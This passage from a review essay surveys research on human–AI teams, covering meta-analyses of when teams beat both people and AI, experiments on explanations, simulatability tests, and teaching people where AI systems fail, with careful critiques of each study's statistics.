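| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation: effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation: average g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy: effect sizes | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy: average g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the 2026 one is a real replication. It does not show that synergy has become rarer, because the intervals overlap and the average shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed.

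The synergy figure for generative AI is also much less secure than the augmentation figure. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 contributed to the augmentation average, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. The augmentation average is also uncertain because smaller experiments reported larger gains in both analyses, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

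Results also vary widely between experiments. I², which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, exceeds 90% for both outcomes in both analyses. In the 2024 analysis, the team beat its better member in 140 of the 315 effect sizes (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a negative average that its own team will do worse than its better member.

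### Which teams win

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat both members by a g of 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so the team did worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so the team did better than either alone.

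The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. That may be true, but the pattern could occur without it. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and the AI's advice usually improved that decision somewhat. Any improvement counts as synergy if the person starts ahead of the AI, but even a large one may leave her behind the AI if she starts far below it. The people judging hotel reviews gained 14 points from the AI, while the people classifying birds gained only nine.

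On this reading, better AI makes people more accurate but makes synergy harder to achieve. The 2026 results are consistent with this. Augmentation was larger where the AI performed better alone (p = 0.007), and the AI performed much better than people on decision tasks but roughly as well as them on creation tasks, such as writing.

Creation tasks also looked more promising than decision tasks in 2024, with an average synergy of 0.19 against −0.27. The difference is statistically significant, but the estimate for creation tasks is based on 34 effect sizes, and the true value could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks contain routine parts, which a person can leave to the AI while supplying the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then had to choose between them.

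That suggests giving each member a separate part of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had done so:

- Physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient mattered, and it then produced an assessment. The team was 93% accurate, against 87% for the AI and 75% for the therapists.
- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed on the rest. The team reached 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
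- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

With more evidence available by 2026, division of labour was associated with both greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). The synergy result is fragile because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They call these analyses exploratory and want experiments that vary the division of labour directly.

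### What the pooled results show about explanations

The 2024 analysis found no sign that explanations help. The supplement to its preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives the averages:

| | With explanations (142 effect sizes) | Without explanations (228 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Synergy | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to spend less effort on explanations and more on the division of labour. Two years later, *AutoAnalysis* found greater augmentation when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but it reports no such link for synergy.

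The two analyses differ on augmentation but don't really contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of system. An older classifier's explanation might be a few highlighted words or a bar chart. A language model's explanation is more text, and it may contain facts and arguments that a person can use directly in her own work. These help her as extra advice, whether or not they give her insight into the model.

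Another problem is that the 2026 test compares experiments that included explanations with other experiments that didn't, which may differ in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Chance is less likely to account for the result, since a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 25 tests. Neither analysis links synergy to explanations, but few experiments in the newer one tested the AI alone, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

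In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest why explanations might have failed in the older experiments. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Participants could read the AI's reasons but could not learn which kinds of reason tend to accompany mistakes. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 data and found a synergy of −0.31 for explanations without feedback and 0.30 for explanations with it. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

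The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The preprint by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) lists ten papers that provided feedback, only four of which tested explanations. One of the four, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), compared advice with and without explanations and found no conclusive advantage for explanations. The explanations were therefore probably not the reason that team did well.

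Direct comparisons of this kind are better evidence than pooled averages, and they suggest that the content of an explanation matters. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's detection of deceptive text but helped them little in judging sentiment, where the explanations added little to what people already knew. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only the AI's prediction outperformed the AI, compared with a smaller share of those who also read explanations designed to persuade.

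### Ordering stock with a language model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams did beat both baselines. In a classroom game, 69 participants each managed the stock of a single product. Every round, they chose how much to order and then saw the actual demand. They earned a profit on each unit sold and paid to store whatever was left. A conventional optimisation algorithm recommended an order on the assumption that demand would follow its past pattern and deliveries would arrive as promised. A language model was given that recommendation, a description of the product and the date, and it proposed its own order with written reasons.

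Each participant played up to three games, each under a different arrangement. Scores are profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

| Who places the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | 0.38 |
| The language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.48 |
| A person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.47 |
| A person, with advice from both | 0.53 |
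| The language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.46 |

People with both kinds of advice scored about 10% higher than the better baseline. They improved on the language model by reacting to sudden changes in demand and anticipating the seasons. In one game, some orders never arrived but still counted as on their way. The model sometimes failed to detect this, and the players then ordered more than it recommended.

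The conditions were favourable, because people and the language model were about equally good and players saw the results of their orders as they went along. The gain also depended on the division of labour, and it disappeared when the model handled the routine orders and the person handled the strategy (last row of the table). Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model could narrow or reverse that gap.

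The human baseline is unusual because the people in it already had the algorithm's advice. Baek and colleagues chose it because it resembles ordinary business practice. But the algorithm scored much lower than the people it advised, so its advice may have lowered their scores, and the experiment does not show how well they would have done without it.

Baek and colleagues also point out that comparing averages can show synergy when no single team has achieved it. Suppose that an AI scores 50, and that half of the people score 40 alone and half score 60. The weaker half copy the AI and get 50, while the stronger half ignore it and get 60. The teams then average 55, which is higher than both the AI's score of 50 and the people's solo average of 50, but no one beats both the AI's score and their own solo score.

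To find out whether individuals gained, the researchers would ideally observe each person playing the same game with and without the language model, but nobody can play it twice without knowing what is coming. They prove instead that the distribution of scores sets a minimum. For each person without the model, take the better of her score and the model's. If 70% of these baseline scores are at or below some value, but only 40% of team scores are, then at least 30% of people must have gained from working with the model. Formally,

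share who gain ≥ the largest value of F_baseline(t) − F_team(t),

where F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. The estimates for the three games are 60%, 30% and 36%. These are probably too high. There were only about 20 people per arrangement in each game, and with samples that small the largest gap is usually above zero even when nobody gains. The average individual gain was clearly positive in only one game.

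The experiment also can't show that the model's reasons helped, because no group saw its recommended order without them.

### Parole decisions and fairness

A team might improve fairness as well as accuracy. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. They built the candidates' profiles from the Broward County records that Rudin used, but repeated each criminal history for Black and white men and women, so that race and sex did not predict reoffending. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, and filled the charts with random figures.

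Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, unsurprisingly, since the advice was worthless. The reported benefit was in fairness. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between their accuracy on Black candidates and on white ones. The average gap was 27 percentage points for people alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and the chart. The gap between men and women shrank from 24 points to 17 and then 11. Participants rated the system with charts as the least usable.

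The number of cases probably explains most of this. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts. One extra mistake on one racial group creates a gap of 25 points when each group has four cases, but only about six points when each has 16. An unbiased participant who was 60% accurate on both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance, which is very close to what the experiment found. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found the added variability to be non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

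Their results on parole denials support the same conclusion. The average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% for people alone to 63% with the charts. Half of the candidates reoffended, so at 60% accuracy people must have made more correct denials than wrong ones in total. The average of participants' individual percentages can fall below 50% only because some participants denied parole very rarely, which makes their percentages unreliable. To test whether the charts reduce bias, an experiment would need to give people the same number of cases in every condition.

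## Can people predict where an AI system will succeed or fail?

A person improves on a good AI only by overruling it on cases it gets wrong, so she needs some idea of where it fails. Explanations might give her one, but in ordinary use people judge more crudely, by watching the system answer a few questions and guessing how it will do on the rest.

### What people infer from one answer

People use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer others correctly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the human generalisation function. To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections,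 which cover subjects such as law and mathematics as well as reasoning puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and took most of the next stage's pairs from those it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

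On 492 new pairs, BERT distinguished those that changed people's estimates from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair of the first kind above a random pair of the second, so guessing scores 0.5.) A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. They also seem to react more to failure than to success, since BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

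Regular habits can still mislead people, and Vafa and colleagues argue that a stronger model may then serve them worse than a weaker one. They imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which most people would expect to be easier. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 of each kind of calculus. She sees that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, so she gives it only those 60 questions and gets no errors. The stronger model impresses her, so she gives it all 100 and gets 20 errors. She also gets 20 more right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how harmful an error is.

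To look for this in real models, they compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the predicted belief that it will. Each question then scores

*y b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

and the researchers divide the average by its highest possible value. A larger α puts more weight on misplaced confidence. Setting α to 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, while 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and the small model Alpaca had the worst (0.466). With α at 99, Alpaca came first (0.392) and GPT-4 last (0.379).

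This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the division removes any credit for getting fewer wrong. The two scores imply that people would give either model slightly over a 60% chance of correctly answering a question it was about to fail. The difference between the models is about one percentage point, estimated from 500 sampled pairs, and could easily be noise. A user who put the same questions to both models would still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4. I think the result shows only that people are no better at anticipating a strong model's failures than a weak one's.

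### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make such mistakes because they expect a machine to struggle with whatever people find hard. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model solved 82% and the average person 67%, but the model's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Other participants then predicted the results. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, they lowered their estimate by about 0.65 points when predicting a person and by 0.32 points when predicting ChatGPT, for which the right adjustment was zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

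Practice did not fully stop people from judging the AI as if it were a person. In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants assigned ten more problems of each type. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% chose the best division. When it was presented as a "black box", those shares were 15% and 73%. Participants in the black-box group knew no more about how the AI worked, but they had less reason to think of it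 as a person.

The same habit can make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that usually gave highly useful answers. If asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is much stranger. Of the parents who saw stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable ones.

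In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, and they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones fail less often. That doesn't necessarily make their failures easier to predict, because people can learn only from failures they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They then replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three current models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. The evidence on current models is indirect, since the original users never saw the new answers. Also, a user who says nothing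 may still have noticed the mistake.

### Errors that people can learn

Some patterns of error are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define an AI's error boundary as the division between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. A person's mental model, in their sense, is her own idea of where that division lies. They expected three things to affect how well she could learn it:

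- **Parsimony.** "Fails on older patients with high blood pressure" is easier to learn than a description that needs a second clause about younger patients with low blood pressure.
- **Stochasticity.** A description is harder to learn if the AI fails on only some of the cases that fit it, or also fails on others.
- **Number of features.** The more a person can see about each case, the more possible patterns she has to consider.

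Researchers tested this with a game in which players inspected objects on a factory line with an AI called Marvin. Players couldn't tell which objects were defective themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. A "compute" button gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting advice therefore paid off, on average, only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

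Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. One player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to overrule it on those, and then made another mistake on a red one. Most of this player's mistakes came before about round 45.

Players earned more when a single clause, such as "red and square", described Marvin's failures than when two were needed. They earned less when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the description and on no others, players still improved with practice. When Marvin failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, players made the right choice only about half the time and barely improved.

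That last condition also gave players little reason to learn. Marvin was 85% reliable on the objects where they should have trusted him, so accepting his advice earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, and a cautious player could press "compute" every time and lose very little. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably removed some who tried to learn but failed. The game is good evidence that people can learn neat patterns of error, but weaker evidence of how much irregularity they can handle.

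A model's error boundary is different from its decision rule, so a readable model helps people predict its errors only if they know something about the subject that the model leaves out. Anyone can use the 500 km rule to predict the bicycle forecasts, but it takes a mechanic to suspect that the forecasts may be wrong for old bicycles.

People who understand an AI's error pattern can better judge when to use the AI, and can sometimes prevent the conditions that cause it to fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of work in a US defence research programme on explainable AI, describes a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the players' AI. In one version, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this made better choices about when to use the AI,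 and could position their own units to lure enemies out of that quadrant. The review suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one.

### When an update makes the AI better and the team worse

A software update can make what a user has learned about where the software makes mistakes useless. Suppose an insurance clerk uses software to read 100 claim forms. It reads all 80 typed forms correctly and gets all 20 handwritten ones wrong. She accepts its reading of the typed forms and reads the handwritten ones herself, getting 18 right, so the team gets 98 right. An update then improves the software from 80 correct forms to 90, made up of 72 typed and 18 handwritten. If she keeps dividing the work the same way, the software gets 72 typed forms right and she gets 18 handwritten ones right, so the team's total falls by eight to 90.

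*Beyond Accuracy* summarises earlier experiments in which Bansal and colleagues found that more accurate updates can hurt a team in this way. They measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of previously correct cases that the new version still gets right. For the clerk's software, this is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Developers can raise compatibility by penalising new errors during training on cases that the old version got right. This may reduce accuracy, but the clerk would have been better off with a smaller improvement confined to handwriting.

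It also matters whether the AI's errors fall on cases where people feel confident. In theory those are the best places for errors because people can correct them, but Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that such errors also destroy trust, so people then ignore the AI on the cases where they need it. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be accurate elsewhere. In tests that modelled how people would respond, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. The risk is that the first model will also agree with people who are confident and wrong.

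### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. They ask for the model's output, whether or not it is correct. A typical test has four steps:

1. The person sees an input and the model's output.
2. She predicts the model's output on a new or altered input.
3. She predicts it again after reading an explanation of the original output.
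4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the model actually does.

The effect of the explanation is the average improvement between the two predictions over many cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses such a two-phase design, with both human users and language models making the predictions.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal with distinguishing two versions of the simulatability test in 2020. In forward simulation, a person uses an explanation to help predict a model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. Forward tests need care because an explanation of the output the person is trying to predict may reveal it.

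If-then explanations did well in an early test. Anchors, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, searches for a condition that almost guarantees a model's output whatever the other features are. For the ten-year-old bicycle, "ten years old or more" would be a perfect anchor, since the network then forecasts a breakdown at any distance. In their user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour more precisely and with less effort than people with linear explanations or none. But an anchor applies only where its condition holds, so this one doesn't cover a six-year-old bicycle. When Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including anchors, they found clear benefits only from feature weights with tables of data and from comparisons with typical examples in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not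 predict which ones would help.

People can test a language model's explanation of its own answer by using it to predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model answers that dolphins can swim and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would infer that the model will also answer yes when asked whether starfish can swim. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers may be true. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) uses this example to explain a method from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A language model generates related questions from the explanation, people infer the answers where they can, and researchers compare the inferred answers with the model's real ones. Precision measures how often the two match. Generality measures how varied the questions are, since an explanation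 that covers only near-copies of the original question could have perfect precision and still teach people very little about the model.

Recent results with language models as predictors conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found useful predictive information in the self-explanations of every model it evaluated, and signs that models know things about themselves that an outside observer does not. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's written reasons with verbal lists of the features that influenced its answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that written reasons have proved much more useful in such comparisons.

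But when Karvonen and colleagues gave five predictors of varying strength explanations from two models, the predictors did no better than when they read the conversation alone. After the two models were trained further, their explanations helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and many of these were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may conflict with the positive ones because the tasks were different.

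None of this shows how the explanations affect people. A language model may be able to predict another model's answer without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises in its subtitle. A person who knows less than the predicting model might gain more from the explanation, or might be more easily misled by a fluent one.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

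Developers can describe an AI's error boundary to people instead of leaving them to work it out from answers or explanations. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers write short accounts of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of these accounts in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers asked participants to describe such groups for themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better.

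Their method, IntegrAI, starts from cases with known answers, along with records of how people answered alone and when they chose to rely on the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for regions where people should change their behaviour. A region consists of all the cases within some distance of a central point, and it carries a recommendation to use the AI or ignore it. The search maximises

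gain = errors under people's usual behaviour − errors under the recommendation.

If people usually get 60 of the 100 cases in a region right but would get 80 right by using the AI, the gain is 20. Each region must also be neither too small nor too large, and the same recommendation must suit most of its cases. The algorithm adds regions one at a time, counting only gains that earlier regions haven't achieved.

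A language model then describes each region in words, starting from captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside. The algorithm looks for a case outside the region that fits the description too well and a case inside that fits it badly, and the language model rewrites the description to account for both. In one example, the region contained night-time pictures of empty highways. The first description didn't mention the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention the absence of cars. A picture of a busy city street at night exposed the omission, and the final description specified an uncongested highway.

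People learn the rules in a series of lessons, a process the researchers call onboarding. In each lesson, the learner tries a case from one region and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the rule, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more examples. She later repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road pictures. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants saw the relevant recommendation beside each case, and only some of them had gone through onboarding first.

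| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after lessons, plus recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | not tested |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised the team's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, making it more accurate than either the AI or people alone. People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. It is less clear that the rules were responsible. Participants who got practice and feedback without the rules, on cases that a different algorithm had selected, scored only 2.2 points lower, with a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference. Feedback may explain much of the improvement,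 as Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of older experiments would suggest.

On exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Recommendations without lessons seemed to reduce accuracy by about five points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people about some errors. They also mention the 20-point gap between people and the AI, which matters because telling people to ignore the AI does little good if they don't know the answer themselves.

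Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on exam questions. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern worth teaching. They assessed groups of questions with two measures:

- coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors
- error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

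A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. Every mathematics subject qualified, as did two health subjects that accounted for 36.7% of the errors in that field.

IntegrAI's descriptions did not match the known patterns very well. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate the match from 1 to 5, and IntegrAI scored 2.40 on the mathematics subjects. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored 4.47.

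They also objected to judging the lessons by team accuracy, because a person may learn that the AI is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer. In their own test, 20 people said whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after being taught Mozannar and colleagues' original descriptions. Eighteen improved at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). The test had no untaught comparison group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions twice.

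The lessons also made people worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that they didn't fit. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but they show a difficulty with any written rule about errors, because the person still has to recognise which cases it covers.

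Stronger models may have fewer failure patterns that people can be taught. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups of problems worth teaching users about for GPT-3.5, which covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found one group, which covered 11.2%. A lower threshold for choosing groups would add more of them, but people would have to distrust the AI on many questions it gets right. For the other 88.8% of GPT-4o's errors, a user with only that one rule would have to spot the mistake in the answer itself.

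## Do explanations help people notice an AI system's mistakes?

In most of the large experiments on this question, explanations did little to help people detect an AI system's errors, and in some they made detection worse. Explanations seem useful to people who have no rule about where an AI fails and so must catch its mistakes one case at a time. If the software shows its formula, or marks the words or image regions behind its answer, a bad reason should reveal a bad answer. In the experiments, explanations helped most reliably when they made the answer quick to check.

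### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact it uses by a fixed number and adds up the results.

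Only the presentation of the model varied. Some participants saw a version that used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one that used all eight. About half of each group could read the multipliers, and the rest could not see how the model calculated its prices. The researchers built the two versions to predict the same price for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people saw of the model.

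The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments with known selling prices, they judged twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. Write *m* for the model's price, *g* for the person's guess at it, *e* for the person's own estimate and *a* for the actual selling price. The main measures were:

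- simulation error = |*m* − *g*|
- deviation from the model = |*m* − *e*|
- prediction error = |*a* − *e*|

Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last one was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million. It would have predicted about $800,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who could see the multipliers had enough information to work this out.

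The open two-feature model was by far the easiest to predict. People's guesses of its prices were, on average, $129,000 closer than their guesses for the open eight-feature model, which was the hardest to predict. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people with an open model corrected the model's price less than people with a closed one. Those with the open two-feature model barely corrected it, giving an average estimate of $1.48 million. On the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with an open model also made larger prediction errors than people with a closed one. People with no model made smaller errors than either group.

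Having a model helped people predict the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately, though they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Showing people the model's internals made little difference for these apartments. People followed a two-feature model with visible internals no more closely than an eight-feature model with hidden ones, and average prediction errors in the four groups differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

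A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people, and gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This time, people with open and closed models corrected the mistakes about equally well. Perhaps they had noticed the odd layouts before the model could distract them. They also saw their own first estimate on the screen as they revised, whereas participants in the earlier experiments saw their guess at the model's price and may have stuck close to it.

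The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw no warning again corrected the open model less than the closed one. Those who saw the warning corrected both models more, and by similar amounts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible multipliers probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

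This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded where participants looked. The warning also asked them to consider the unusual layout when making their predictions, which comes close to telling them to depart from the model. All the evidence on mistakes comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented. Still, the harm from the open model appeared in three experiments with different participants, and the researchers had expected the opposite. The participants were lay people, and an estate agent might be more likely to notice that the model valued a bathroom at $350,000.

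### When the person and the AI are equally good

Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they agree blindly.

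Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and test items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, close to what people had achieved in pilot studies. All assisted participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. On the reviews, participants could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI's accuracy.

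The teams achieved synergy on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not detectably improve their accuracy beyond showing people the AI's answer and confidence score. On beer reviews, teams were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate with highlights supporting the AI's answer. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

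Highlights can mislead readers. Someone who sees praise highlighted in the opening sentence of a review may stop there and miss the complaint at the end. When Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' written comments, 42% mentioned using the explanations, some to read faster, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

The researchers tried several remedies. One version highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This version also gave them no help with mistakes the AI made confidently. Replacing the computer-generated highlights with phrases picked by one of the researchers didn't help either, although participants rated those phrases as more useful.

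Book reviews were an exception, as highlights supporting the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that they relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. A few unusual items could account for the difference between tasks, since the AI was wrong on only eight reviews of each kind and seven law questions.

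If-then rules have not done better at exposing mistakes, though they can help people predict a model's outputs. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, 300 people predicted either a stranger's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some saw the AI's prediction alone, and others saw it with an anchor, a rule giving a condition sufficient for that prediction. Participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but the anchors did not measurably improve it. Of the 200 people who had AI advice, only 14 were more accurate than their AI, ten without an explanation and four with one. Chance could produce that gap, and with 50 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from anchors. There was little reason to expect a large benefit, because an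 anchor describes a wrong output as accurately as a right one.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

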